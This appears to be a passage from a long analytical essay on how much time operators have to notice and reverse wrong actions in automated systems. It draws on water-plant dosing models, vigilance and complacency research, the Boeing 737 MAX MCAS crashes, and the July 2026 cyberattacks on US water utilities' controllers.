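In the example, the 51 minutes end when the water in the large tank becomes harmful, before anyone has drunk it. Suppose the water then takes four hours to reach the first tap. If harm is defined as contaminated water reaching a tap, the process safety time is about 4 hours 51 minutes, but the operator does not automatically get four more hours.

If the only valve is at the tank's outlet, somebody must close it within the same 51 minutes, because harmful water leaves the tank after that. The long pipe only delays the harm. If there is another valve just before the first customer, staff have most of the four hours to reach it. A warning not to drink the water might also work if people receive it in time. But restoring the setpoint is no longer enough after 51 minutes. In his estimate for Oldsmar, the sheriff did not specify which of these two harms he meant.

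The threshold for harm matters as much as the location. If harm begins at 500 ppm instead of 1,000, the window for the large tank falls from 51 minutes to 22. An analyst who counts a breach of a water-quality limit as harm will probably find a shorter window than one who counts only serious injury.

The second example in the Process Safety Leadership Group's fuel-storage guidance is similar. The tank has a floating roof that rises with the fuel and would strike a beam when the fuel reached 19.5 metres, half a metre below the top. An alarm at 19.72 metres would give the operator time to prevent a spill, but it would sound five and a half minutes after the roof hit the beam. The group counts damage to the roof as harm, so it moves the alarm down to 19.22 metres.

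### Several faults at once

One operator may have to deal with several faults in the same period. According to *Getting the most from your safety alarms* (Fialkowski, Garcia and Sands), ISA-18.2 suggests an average of about six alarms an hour for each operator and treats about twelve as the most that anyone can manage. That allows ten minutes for each alarm at the lower rate and five at the higher. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) explains the ten minutes as about the time an operator is expected to take to assess the problem, correct it and see the readings turn around before being ready for the next alarm.

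Suppose an intruder raises the dose in five large tanks at once and one operator needs 10 minutes to correct each. Process alarms leave 46 minutes, which is enough to correct four tanks but not the fifth, which would be finished at 50 minutes. Command alarms go off 5.5 minutes earlier and leave 51 minutes, just enough time to correct all five. With only one large tank, the earlier alarm made no difference.

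The order of work matters when the faults have different deadlines. If one fault allows 45 minutes and another allows 12, an operator who needs 10 minutes for each can correct both only by starting with the more urgent one. Alarm priorities should help with this choice, and exida advises plants to base them on both the possible consequences and the time available. The NRC notes that crews who are slow with early actions have less time for later ones, and that simultaneous events may need the same staff. A second operator can help if the tasks are separate and both people have access to the controls.

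Faults in the same equipment can also make the harm happen sooner. If two pumps each add the excess dose to the large tank, the concentration reaches 1,000 ppm after about 25 minutes instead of 51, so the operator must make two corrections in about half the time. If the operator stops the first overdose 10 minutes after the process alarm, when the tank is at about 560 ppm, the deadline for stopping the second moves from about 25 to about 38 minutes after the original error.

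A single fault can also set off many alarms. At the Milford Haven refinery in Wales, operators received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion, an average of one every 2.4 seconds, according to exida. Surely far fewer than 275 separate faults caused them, but the operators still had to find the alarms that mattered. Emerson lists the usual steps for a single alarm, which include silencing it, opening the right display and diagnosing the problem before changing anything. Even an alarm that needs no correction takes up some of the time available to intervene, because the operator has to look at it to find that out.

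## How quickly and reliably operators respond

The time budget in the previous section mostly assumed an operator who needs 10 minutes to deal with a problem. Actual times vary widely, and some operators never respond, because they miss or misread the problem. When no alarm sounds, an operator may take longer to notice a problem than to correct it.

### Watching for rare events

During the Second World War, British radar observers on aircraft noticed fewer and fewer submarines as their patrols went on, despite extensive training and good reason to stay alert. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. Shalev describes the resulting test in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A six-inch pointer moved around a blank white face in equal steps, one per second. Twelve times in 20 minutes it skipped a step, and the participant had to report each skip. Some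 participants watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hour sessions separated by a half-hour break.

According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour of a two-hour session and more slowly after that. Participants who took a break recovered completely. In another version of the experiment, Mackworth told participants to expect more skips while an aircraft on a second display crossed a danger zone, but this made no difference. A telephone message after an hour encouraging them to try harder sharply improved their performance.

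Many laboratories have since found the same decline. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, plots results from three of them, each using about 30 signals an hour. In one, detection fell from about 85 percent to 75. In the other two, it fell from around 70 percent to just above 50, after 80 and 120 minutes. Even fresh observers missed between 15 and 30 percent of the signals. Teichner (1972) compared 37 experiments with simple signals and found that detection depended mainly on how well people did at the start and on the signal itself. A plant may therefore gain more from making a wrong setpoint easier to notice than from shortening shifts. Shifts would also have to be very short to help, because the National Academies found that the decline is complete 20 to 35 minutes into the watch and that at least half of it occurs in the first 15.

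Researchers still disagree about the cause. Observers may become less able to tell a signal from the background, or they may demand stronger evidence before they report one. The National Academies thought the second explanation fitted many experiments, with real losses of sensitivity only in very demanding tasks. *The vigilance decrement* adds a third possibility, that people stop paying attention for a while. The remedy depends on the cause. Occasional test signals might help operators who have stopped expecting real ones, since people detect frequent signals more reliably than rare ones, but an operator who is looking away from the display needs an audible alarm.

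A control room differs from Mackworth's test in ways that make noticing both harder and easier. An operator may see a dangerous setpoint once in a career, whereas Mackworth's participants saw 36 skips an hour. But a wrong setpoint stays on the screen until someone changes it, while a skip was over in a second. Operators also have more varied work. When Adams and colleagues gave observers between 6 and 36 sources to watch, detection declined little or not at all over several hours, though the observers still missed signals. But in an experiment by Jerison, watching three displays made the decline begin at once. These experiments give designers good reason not to assume that an operator on duty is watching closely, though they can't supply a detection rate for a water plant.

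### When the automation usually works

An operator who supervises reliable equipment has little reason to keep checking it. Researchers call the resulting decline in monitoring "complacency", although it is a fairly sensible way to allocate effort. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. Most plant operators work under these conditions, taking samples and receiving deliveries while the dosing runs by itself.

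*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) gives the example of a Northwest Airlines jet that crashed in 1987 after taking off from Detroit with its flaps and slats wrongly set. The crew relied on an automatic system to warn them of a wrong setting, but it had failed. Only one person on board survived.

Even an operator who is watching a process may understand it less well than one who controls it. Endsley and Kiris tested this in 1995 with a navigation task partly automated by an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. When the program failed, people who understood the situation less well took longer to decide what to do. People who had kept more control over the task lost less awareness of the situation. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working on a problem to passively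 receiving information about it. The operator of an automated plant may therefore understand the process less well when they have to diagnose a fault quickly.

This finding suggests giving people part of the work. Kaber and Endsley tried ten ways of dividing a task between person and computer. Thirty students tried to eliminate coloured boxes before they reached the centre of a screen, in four ten-minute trials. In two of the trials, the automation handed full control back to them three times, for a minute each. Students handled the most boxes when they chose the strategy themselves and the computer helped carry it out. They did worse when the computer also helped to generate strategies. The most boxes expired under fully manual control, so the experiment does not support returning to it.

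It is less certain whether such a middle level also helps people recover from a failure. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* notes that few studies had tested this systematically and that their results were mixed. According to slides hosted by NASA, a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails. The slides propose making automation more transparent, so that people can follow what it is doing, to reduce the problems while keeping the benefits. Another remedy is to hand control back to the operator from time to time. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats this as a well-established way to prevent complacency, and reproduces the effect in a computer model of human performance.

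### A model of periodic checks

Few operators stare at one number all day. Suppose that an operator checks the screen every P minutes and, after noticing a wrong action, needs r minutes to diagnose and correct it. If the intervention window is W minutes, the operator must notice the error within W − r minutes of its start. Since the error can begin at any point between two checks, the chance of catching it in time is:

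chance of catching the error = (W − r) / P

The operator's chance of catching an error in time is the intervention window minus the response time, divided by the time between checks. If the result is negative, the chance is zero, and if it is 1 or more, the operator is certain to catch the error. With a check every 30 minutes and 10 minutes to respond, a 25-minute window gives a chance of (25 − 10) / 30, or 50 percent. A 10-minute window gives zero, because the operator would have to notice the error the instant it began. The operator is certain to catch the error only if the window is at least 40 minutes.

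| Intervention window | Check every 30 minutes | Check every 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0% | 0% |
| 15 minutes | 17% | 33% |
| 25 minutes | 50% | 100% |
| 40 minutes | 100% | 100% |

*Chance of catching a wrong action when the operator needs 10 minutes to respond*

In the tank example from the previous section, the large tank has a window of 51 minutes, so half-hourly checks would be enough. The small tank's window is 51 seconds, which is too short for any realistic schedule of checks. At Oldsmar, if the sheriff's lower estimate of 24 hours was right, even one careful check every 12 hours would have left ample time.

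The first of the model's several generous assumptions is that the error is visible as soon as it begins. A changed setpoint is, but a stuck pump shows up only when a reading changes. If the reading takes five and a half minutes to look abnormal, the chance in the 25-minute window falls from 50 percent to 32 percent.

It also assumes that the operator recognises the error at every check. If the operator recognises it only 80 percent of the time, the 50 percent falls to 40. A longer window allows several checks, but a second check by the same operator helps less than an independent one would, because an operator who has dismissed an odd reading may well dismiss it again half an hour later.

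Finally, the model assumes that checks are regular and that the timing of the error is independent of them. If the operator checks at random, on average every 30 minutes, the chance of a check in time in the 25-minute window is 1 − e^(−15/30), or 39 percent, because some of the gaps are long. Regular checks are therefore better against accidents. However, an intruder who knows the schedule can strike just after a check, which leaves the operator no chance in that window, while random checks would still give a 39 percent chance.

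### Time and the chance of error

After the operator notices the problem, diagnosis and correction can still take too long. Reliability analysts estimate this risk by treating the response time as a range instead of a single number. A common choice is the lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve in which a few responses take much longer than the rest. If the median response takes m minutes and the operator has t minutes after noticing, then:

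chance of being late = 1 − Φ(ln(t / m) / σ)

Here σ measures how widely response times vary, and Φ is the standard normal distribution, which converts the result into a probability. The NRC figures in the previous section correspond to a σ of about 0.29. At that value, an operator whose median response time is 10 minutes is late 26 percent of the time with 12 minutes available, and less than 1 percent of the time with 20.

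An operator can also respond in time but incorrectly. If 5 percent of responses are wrong, the total chance of failure with 20 minutes available is about 5.7 percent. Extending the time to 30 minutes eliminates nearly all late responses, but 5 percent of responses will still be wrong unless the operator uses the extra time to discover the mistake.

Process plants often use a much simpler rule. exida takes it from *Safety Integrity Level Selection*, a 2002 book by Marszal and Scharpf. The rule credits an operator with a 90 percent chance of success, which means a probability of failure on demand of 0.1, if four conditions hold:

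- there are ample indications that the plant needs to shut down;
- the operator has had training in the right response;
- the operator has more than 20 minutes to carry it out;
- the operator is always monitoring the process, with someone to take over during breaks.

If any of the conditions is not met, the operator gets no credit. One company that exida mentions gives no credit to any alarm with a process safety time under 10 minutes.

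These are planning values and do not measure how often operators succeed. An operator with 19 minutes is not certain to fail, and on the lognormal curve would be late only about 1 percent of the time. The sharp cutoff is cautious and stops designers from arguing for credit minute by minute. At 20 minutes, the rule also allows for a failure rate more than ten times the chance of being late, which leaves room for wrong diagnoses and missed signals. The fourth condition, "always monitoring", is the hardest to believe given Mackworth's findings, because without an alarm people monitor poorly after half an hour.

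The credit matters because analysts multiply it by the failure probabilities of the other safeguards. In exida's example, a plant loses its cooling water once every two years, and the operator has a 20 percent chance of failing to respond correctly. With the other safeguards included, this works out to about one fire in 48,000 years, compared with one in about 9,500 if the operator gets no credit. A generous estimate of human performance can therefore make an automatic shutdown look unnecessary. exida thinks even an 80 percent success rate may be too generous, because the most serious alarms tend to arrive during major upsets, when operators are busiest.

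Under the American nuclear standard mentioned earlier, plants validate their time limits for the particular task, while the process-industry rule applies one threshold to every operator and task. Validation takes more work, but it can show that a job assumed to take ten minutes takes 25 because the valve is behind a locked door.

### Why a fast reaction may be wrong

Research on automated driving deals with much shorter times. When a car can no longer drive itself, it signals the driver to take over. In one simulator experiment, drivers received this signal either five or seven seconds before they would reach an obstacle. Both groups could take control within a couple of seconds. Drivers with five seconds braked more often and had less time to check their blind spots, while those with seven used part of the extra time to decide what to do.

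Two more seconds of warning would have looked nearly worthless if the experimenters had recorded only how soon drivers took control. Takeover time usually ends when the driver starts to steer or brake, which may be well before the danger is over. The NRC's time for a nuclear action, by contrast, runs until the plant has reached the desired condition. Drivers' two-second responses don't show that a plant operator could respond that fast, because drivers can see the obstacle in front of them and already have the controls within reach.

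Drivers are also fast only when the problem is obvious. In two simulator experiments, with 24 and 27 participants, drivers needed to intervene about every three minutes. They responded quickly to a stop sign, a crossing pedestrian or a braking car ahead, but often did not react when the automation failed. They had far more practice than a plant operator who meets a fault once a year. In other simulator research, drivers responded to critical events much later when the car was driving itself than when they were driving, possibly because they were waiting for its alarm.

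An operator's quickest response is often a habit, which helps only if the problem is the usual one. An operator who is used to raising the alkali dose whenever the pH drops will cause an overdose if the low reading comes from a failing sensor.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software on Boeing's 737 MAX airliner. When a sensor indicated that the aircraft was meeting the oncoming air at too steep an angle, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. Faulty sensor readings activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

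Boeing had considered that MCAS might act when it shouldn't, and had counted on the pilots to correct it. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the stabiliser's movement, counter it at once with the normal controls, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser if it continued. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the aircraft, allowed manufacturers to assume immediate action. ThePrint, an Indian news outlet, reported that the assumption gave pilots one second to recognise the failure and three more to react.

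Boeing had evidence against this figure. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* says that one of the company's test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a flight simulator and judged the condition "catastrophic". Fortune (2020) quotes a November 2012 email in which one Boeing employee told another that "the reaction time was long" and asked whether to raise the risk rating. Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA's interests within the company knew of the result but did not pass it on, and no specific rule required them to.

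| Crew | Time to respond to MCAS |
|---|---|
| Assumed in the safety assessment | 4 seconds |
| Boeing test pilot in a simulator | More than 10 seconds |
| Lion Air crew on the day before the crash | 3 minutes 40 seconds to stop it |
| Lion Air crew in the crash | Never stopped it |

The test pilot took at least two and a half times the assumed time, and an airline pilot with no reason to expect the failure would probably not be faster. The result was a reason to run more tests with ordinary crews, even though one pilot's time doesn't establish how pilots in general would perform.

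Boeing's untested assumption that pilots would respond in four seconds also affected the design. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* explains that this assumption was one reason Boeing classed the failure as "major", a milder category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The House committee found that, at that rating, Boeing did not have to provide redundant features such as a second sensor for MCAS to compare with the first. The aircraft carried two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight, so safety depended more on how quickly the pilots responded.

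The simulator tests behind the rating left out most of what made the real failure confusing. Boeing moved the stabiliser directly, so the test pilots noticed the trim wheel turning, the control column growing heavier and the nose dropping. On the real flights, the faulty sensor that triggered MCAS also set off the stick shaker, which warns of a stall, and made the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The pilots had to decide which of several apparent problems to treat first. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for the effect of these alerts. It compared the two crashes with the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, when a series of failure messages did not help the crew find the cause.

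The flight recordings show that pilots can respond repeatedly without solving the problem. MCAS could push the nose down again five seconds after each correction. On the Lion Air flight that crashed, it did so more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement, but towards the end they did not counter it fully. AirInsight reports a finding that Boeing never considered repeated, incompletely corrected activations in its simulator tests. The uncorrected movements could add up until the pilots could no longer hold the nose level with the control column alone.

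The Ethiopian captain first responded about 12 seconds after MCAS began to move the stabiliser, and only partly reversed the movement. He fully countered the second movement, and the crew then apparently used the cutout switches that disconnect the stabiliser's motor. This was the right procedure, but the aircraft was still out of balance and the pilots had to keep pulling back on the controls. The recorded data suggest that the switches were no longer in the cutout position about half a minute before impact. MCAS then moved the stabiliser again and the nose went down.

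Boeing told the House committee that its experts and pilots had discussed a faulty sensor and repeated activation during development, and had seen no need for a redesign because crews could use familiar techniques. The Lion Air crew that flew the day before the crash gives this argument some support. They moved the cutout switches, turned the system back on, saw the problem return, cut it out again and flew to their destination by trimming manually. But they took 55 times as long as the four seconds Boeing had assumed. According to CBS News, Boeing has acknowledged that its assumptions about response time were wrong.

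The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and that the FAA develop proper methods for testing assumptions about pilots, such as the four-second response time. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already found existing methods for assessing human error unsatisfactory in 2002. The NTSB also wanted aircraft to show pilots more clearly which action to take first. This would shorten diagnosis, which took the Lion Air crews far longer than moving a switch.

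### How much training helps

Defenders of human oversight can fairly reply that most of these failures involved people with little preparation. Pilots were largely unaware that MCAS existed, according to the House Transportation Committee (2020), so they could hardly have practised for it. Training has worked elsewhere. Casner (2019) says cockpit automation prevented many familiar kinds of crash but introduced new ones. He gives a concerted effort to educate pilots much of the credit for bringing the new kinds under control.

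Practice can improve people's ability to keep watching. The National Academies describe an experiment by Fisk and Schneider in which people practised a detection task over several hundred trials until it became automatic. Their performance then held steady through the session, while people doing tasks that still needed deliberate effort showed the usual decline. That much practice is far harder to arrange for a rare plant fault that looks different each time than for a simple visual target.

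exida's version of the industry rule puts a number on the benefit. If the plant meets all the conditions for 90 percent success and also drills its staff until the response is automatic, the credit rises to 99 percent. That cuts the assumed failures from one in ten to one in a hundred. exida adds that plants rarely achieve this, because the drilled actions must be a small fraction of all the responses that operators have to know. The 20-minute condition still applies too, so drilling earns no credit for an operator who has five.

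Written instructions are a weaker substitute for practice. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the effects of a faulty sensor and told pilots to leave the cutout switches in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. In the Ethiopian Airlines crash four months later, knowing the procedure did not make it easy to carry out while the stick shaker was going and the controls were heavy. The NTSB notes that pilots get far less practice at handling emergencies than at normal flying, and that stress makes emergencies take more effort to handle.

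Training also improves the response more than it improves noticing. In the periodic-check model, suppose that practice cuts the time to diagnose and correct an error from 10 minutes to five. With a check every 30 minutes, the chance of success in a 25-minute window rises from 50 percent to 67 percent. Checking every 15 minutes without the training would make success certain under the model's assumptions. In a 10-minute window, however, training helps more. It raises the chance from zero to 17 percent, while checking twice as often doesn't help an operator who still needs 10 minutes to respond.

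## Whether the action can be reversed

An operator who notices a wrong action in time and diagnoses it correctly still needs a correction that works. Reversing the action can mean three different things. Cancelling the command means restoring the old setpoint or withdrawing the instruction. Stopping the physical process means slowing the pump or keeping bad water from moving on. Undoing the effect means bringing the water back to normal and dealing with whatever has already left the plant.

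At Oldsmar, whichever account is right, the operator only had to cancel a command, because he acted before the water had changed enough to need cleaning up. Cancelling a command, stopping the equipment and cleaning up the effects are separate jobs, and one can easily succeed without the others. Restoring a setpoint does nothing to a pump that has stuck at full speed, and stopping the pump does not remove the chemical already in the tank. Similarly, a stop command to an AI agent can't recall a message it has already sent. Some effects cannot be undone. For example, staff can flush contaminated water from a pipe, but that does not help anyone who has already drunk it.

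### How long the tank takes to recover

In the earlier example, a large tank with a residence time T of 10 hours went from 100 parts per million (ppm) of caustic soda to the harm threshold of 1,000 in 51 minutes. Suppose the operator restores the normal dose at that moment. Water at 100 ppm now flows in and dilutes the rest, so the concentration after time t is:

C(t) = 100 + 900 × e^(−t/T)

The tank returns to the alarm threshold of 200 ppm when the excess has fallen from 900 ppm to 100 ppm. That takes T × ln(9), or about 22 hours, roughly 26 times as long as the overdose took to do the damage. Recovery is slower because the corrected water is at most 900 ppm weaker than the water it mixes with, while the overdosed water was 11,000 ppm stronger.

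| Dose restored | Tank at that moment | Time to fall back to 200 ppm |
|---|---|---|
| After 3 minutes | 155 ppm | Never exceeds 200 ppm |
| After 15.5 minutes | 380 ppm | About 10 hours |
| After 51 minutes | 1,000 ppm | About 22 hours |

Between the second and third rows, each minute of delay adds about 20 minutes to the recovery, so operators have a reason to hurry even when plenty of the intervention window is left.

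An operator who acts at 1,000 ppm only just prevents the harm as the example defines it. If the operator only restores the setpoint, the tank will keep supplying water above 500 ppm for another eight hours, and real thresholds for harm are too inexact to assume that water is safe. The operator therefore also has to close the tank's outlet to customers. About 32,000 gallons of water above the alarm threshold will already have left the tank, and staff may need to flush it from the pipes.

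An isolated tank does not recover by itself, because dilution depends on water flowing through. Staff could keep the flow going and send the outflow to waste, which would use about 917,000 gallons, more than twice the tank's volume. Draining eight-ninths of the tank, about 370,000 gallons, and refilling it with normally dosed water would be quicker. Refilling takes about nine hours at the plant's usual flow, plus the time to drain. Either way, the plant needs somewhere to put a lot of alkaline water.

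If the operator turns the dosing off instead of restoring it, dilution takes 16 hours rather than 22, but someone must remember to turn it back on. The small tank, with a residence time of 10 minutes, recovers from 1,000 ppm in 22 minutes. A large tank gives the operator more time to catch a mistake, but the mistake takes longer to clear. While the tank is isolated, customers need water from another source.

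### The attacks of July 2026

Operators can't do any of this from a screen that has lost contact with the equipment. That happened to many American water utilities in late July 2026. According to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a public notice dated 30 July, intruders reached PLCs directly exposed to the internet and changed their network addresses and passwords. Operators lost their view of the connected equipment, and in some cases the equipment stopped working. Utilities reported loss of pressure and flooding.

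An intruder can change a password in seconds, but reversing the change may require a site visit. CISA (2026) urged utilities to keep a known clean backup of each controller's program in case a new password locked them out. The attackers had removed the operators' usual means of cancelling a command, so the outcome depended on whether staff could control the process another way. The FBI and EPA list the ability to switch to manual operation among the factors that determined how badly each utility was affected, along with the controller's model and whether it only monitored equipment or also ran it.

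A backup can be untrustworthy too. The FBI, CISA and five other federal agencies report in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) that intruders in an earlier campaign altered the programs inside controllers, disabled shutdown and alarm functions, and falsified operators' displays. The agencies tell utilities to check a backup for malicious changes before restoring it. At least one victim of the July attacks also found altered programs, after staff noticed discrepancies across several sites. Operators who regain their displays may therefore still have to run the plant by hand until somebody has verified the program.

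Counts of the victims vary with the date and the definition. The FBI and EPA knew of incidents in at least seven states by 30 July, and CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* later counted at least 12 states. In late August, CISA released the first federal figure, saying that intruders had targeted more than 100 internet-exposed systems in July (SecureWorld, *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*, 2026). Many of these systems never failed. Minnesota's state IT agency told the Associated Press that it counted a community as affected if investigators had confirmed malicious activity, whether or not water service suffered (Stengle and Tucker, *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant*, 2026).

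US agencies had not publicly named the attackers by late August, according to Slashdot's *More Than 100 Water Systems Were Hit In July Cyberattacks* (2026), which relays a report by The Register. The joint advisory blames Iranian-affiliated groups, but it was last updated days before the wave that hit Minnesota. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on 2 August that intelligence officials thought Iran was probably responsible for that wave too, but had not reached a definite conclusion. President Trump rejected the idea and blamed Minnesota, in remarks quoted in Schneier's *Iran Cyberattacks Against Minnesota Water Systems* (2026).

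Industrial Cyber Brief's *Iran-linked group reported targeting US water and UK energy* (1 December 2026) summarises another report by The Register and labels it "Claimed, not confirmed". It names no victims, so it does not establish who carried out the July attacks. Operators in July needed the same manual controls whoever the attackers were.

### Braham, Plymouth and Clayton County

On a Monday morning, a water plant operator in Braham, Minnesota, a city of about 1,700 people, saw that the city's water tower needed filling but the well wasn't working. "There was power — but there was no controls," the mayor told MPR News (*Cyberattack targets Minnesota cities' water systems*, 2026). The city asked residents to use less water so that the tower would not run out. Workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*).

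Sources disagree about the date. WaterWorld's *Multiple Minnesota water utilities investigate coordinated cyberattack* gives 13 July, but MPR News' *Officials in Minnesota cities say cyberattacks targeted water systems* (2026), published on 27 July, cites a notice that the city posted at about 9:30 that morning. The later date is almost certainly right, because it comes from a same-day report and matches the other attacks in the state. Both dates were Mondays, which would make them easy to confuse.

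The length of the outage is less certain. The mayor said staff had the system running again within an hour and a half, WaterWorld says the plant was offline for nearly two hours, and McLaughlin says the repair took "a couple of hours". Carlson (2026), in *Cyberattacks highlight risks to Minnesota drinking water systems*, says only that the water was back by Monday night. The shorter figures may well be measured from when the outage was discovered, since none of these accounts gives the time the well stopped. Equipment in Plymouth, another Minnesota city, went offline at about half past midnight. If Braham's well stopped at around the same time, it had been off for most of the night before anyone noticed.

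Braham's city administrator told Carlson that a person must be inside the plant to change its chemical feed rate. The attackers could turn off the well but could not have sent the kind of dosing command that officials described at Oldsmar. Stopping a well is also much easier to reverse than a chemical overdose, because the water in the tower stays drinkable and restarting the pump fixes most of the problem.

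Plymouth, a city of about 80,000 people, lost contact with 14 lift stations, which pump sewage uphill, and with the pressure readings from two water towers. Crews disconnected the systems from outside networks and ran everything by hand, public works director Michael Thompson said in CCX Media's *One Week Later* (2026). They restored the links on Tuesday afternoon, according to the City of Plymouth's *Communications restored at Plymouth water facilities* (2026), which adds that water levels and quality were unaffected. The city calls the incident a communications outage, and it isn't clear whether any of the pumps stopped. If they had stopped for long, Thompson said, sewage could have filled the pipes in the street and backed up into basements.

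In Clayton County, near Atlanta, a pump station failed at about 1 a.m. on the same Monday, and some customers had low pressure or no water. Crews restored pressure by about 4 a.m. The county's water authority issued a boil-water notice and lifted it the next day, after tests, according to WABE's *Expert says Georgia water system attack highlights critical security deficiencies*. A week later, the authority said only that unauthorised cyber activity "may have caused or contributed to" the failure, so this case may not belong with the other two. It still shows that undoing the effects of a failure can take much longer than stopping it. When pressure drops, untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes, and restoring the pressure does not prove that none got in.

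Laboratory tests set a minimum for that delay. After an unrelated pressure loss near Minneapolis in July 2025, teams finished collecting samples at about 3 p.m. on the Sunday, and the samples then needed 16 to 18 hours to incubate, according to the Star Tribune's *'Perfect storm' led to Twin Cities suburban boil water advisory*. Faster crews could not have shortened the incubation. In the meantime, the boil notice protected people who heard about it and followed it.

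### What made the stored water useful

Like the large tank in the dosing example, Braham's full tower gave staff time to find the fault before anyone ran out of water. Suppose a tower holds 100,000 usable gallons and its town draws 7,000 an hour. The town can manage without its well for about 14 hours. If the well stops at 12:30 a.m. and the operator discovers this at 9 a.m., a little under six hours of water remain. If residents then halve their use, that water lasts nearly 12 hours. By asking residents to save water, Braham could therefore lengthen the intervention window after the fault had begun, which a plant can seldom do with a chemical overdose.

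In a sewer system, by contrast, empty space in the pipes provides time to respond. Plymouth's pipes would have filled slowly with sewage if the pumps had stopped. Clayton County evidently had too little reserve beyond the failed station to keep the pressure up during the three-hour repair. Its crews responded too late to prevent the pressure loss but early enough to prevent contamination, as far as the tests could detect.

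Stored water also has to be able to reach customers. In the 2025 incident near Minneapolis, the computer that controlled a water tower in Golden Valley stopped communicating. Valves then closed automatically and cut the tower off from the rest of the system, according to FOX 9's *Twin Cities boil water advisory caused by technical failure, low pressure*. The closure, presumably designed as a safe response to a lost signal, helped cause the loss of pressure, and the stored water was of little use until someone could reopen the valves.

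On 11 July 2026, the small Minnesota city of Maple Plain lost the radio link between its water treatment plant and one of its tower and well sites. Somebody had earlier disabled the alarms that should have reported the failure. The city lost water pressure and had to tell residents to boil their water, according to its *July 11, 2026 Water Incident After Action Report* (2026). An attack on 27 July disrupted the city's automatic controls again, but this time plant staff used prepared procedures and kept the water service running without interruption, according to a city press release (City of Maple Plain, 2026).

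The city and its storage were the same in both failures, so the difference was most likely that staff knew about the second one and took over by hand. But the faults were not identical, and the city had already made some corrections after the first failure. Its staff were therefore probably better prepared than most, and a town without a recent failure might have done worse.

These cases suggest that manual fallback depends on storage, which keeps the service going for a while after the controls fail. During that time, a person has to learn of the failure, get to the equipment and find a switch or valve that works without the PLC. If any of these steps takes too long, the reserve runs out and the service stops.

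This is plausible engineering, but the evidence for it comes largely from utilities that coped. By 29 July the public knew the names of only four of the roughly 30 affected systems in Minnesota, because the state classed the rest as nonpublic, according to Carlson, so nobody outside the investigation can say how often manual fallback failed. None of the reports gives the capacity of the towers either, so we can't tell whether Braham had hours to spare or was nearly out of water.

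### The cost of working by hand

After the attack, Braham kept its plant off the internet, so staff had to be inside the building to make any change, as the mayor explains in the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026). The city's public works department has two people, and he said hiring a third would strain the budget. Two people cannot cover a plant day and night for long, and they have other work to do.

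A larger city has more staff but also more stations to check. Suppose a crew needs 20 minutes to drive to a lift station and check it, and no station can safely go more than two hours without a visit. One crew would take 4 hours 40 minutes to visit 14 stations. Two crews would still take 2 hours 20 minutes, so the city would need three. With eight-hour shifts, that is nine crew shifts a day for a job the controllers normally do by themselves. Plymouth operated manually for about a day and a half.

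Remote control exists partly to avoid this expense. Akoto (2026), in *Iranian hackers and America's Achilles heel on water*, notes that it lets a small staff watch distant pumps and receive alarms after hours. A utility that disconnects its controllers keeps intruders out but loses the quickest way to correct an ordinary fault at night. Someone has to drive to the plant first, and the travel time counts against the intervention window. This is probably a good trade for a well that feeds a full tower, but it could be a bad one for a chemical overdose with a 20-minute window unless the plant also has an automatic shutdown.

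Some controllers have a physical switch whose "run" position blocks changes to the program. The FBI and EPA recommend keeping it in that position except during updates. Staff can then still monitor the process remotely, but anyone who wants to change the program must first go to the controller. The agencies advise checking the program before turning the switch to "run", because a bad program would also be locked in.

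Manual operation also has dangers. If an automatic shutdown runs on the same PLC as the pump controls, switching off the PLC disables the shutdown too, leaving the person at the valve as the only safeguard. Coweta County in Georgia switched off its automated system as a precaution after losing contact with its PLCs, according to WSB-TV. That was reasonable when nobody could trust the controllers, but staff then had to provide whatever protection the controllers had given.

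### Skills that automation wears away

As the controls work better, operators run the plant without them less often. Operators who only watch a screen lose practice in the physical tasks they would need in an emergency, such as finding the right valve or judging from a local gauge when to stop a pump. As a result, an operator may diagnose the fault correctly and still be slow at the pump. This loss of practice is in addition to the loss of understanding that Endsley and Kiris found.

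The FBI and EPA advise utilities to "practice and maintain the ability to operate OT systems manually" and to test their backups and standby equipment. Akoto gives similar advice. None of them reports how fast these skills fade or how much practice preserves them, so the advice rests more on experience and common sense than on measurement. A utility could sensibly start a drill with the PLC disconnected and time the whole response, including the drive to the site. The drill could also show, before an attack, whether more than one employee knows where the hand switch is.

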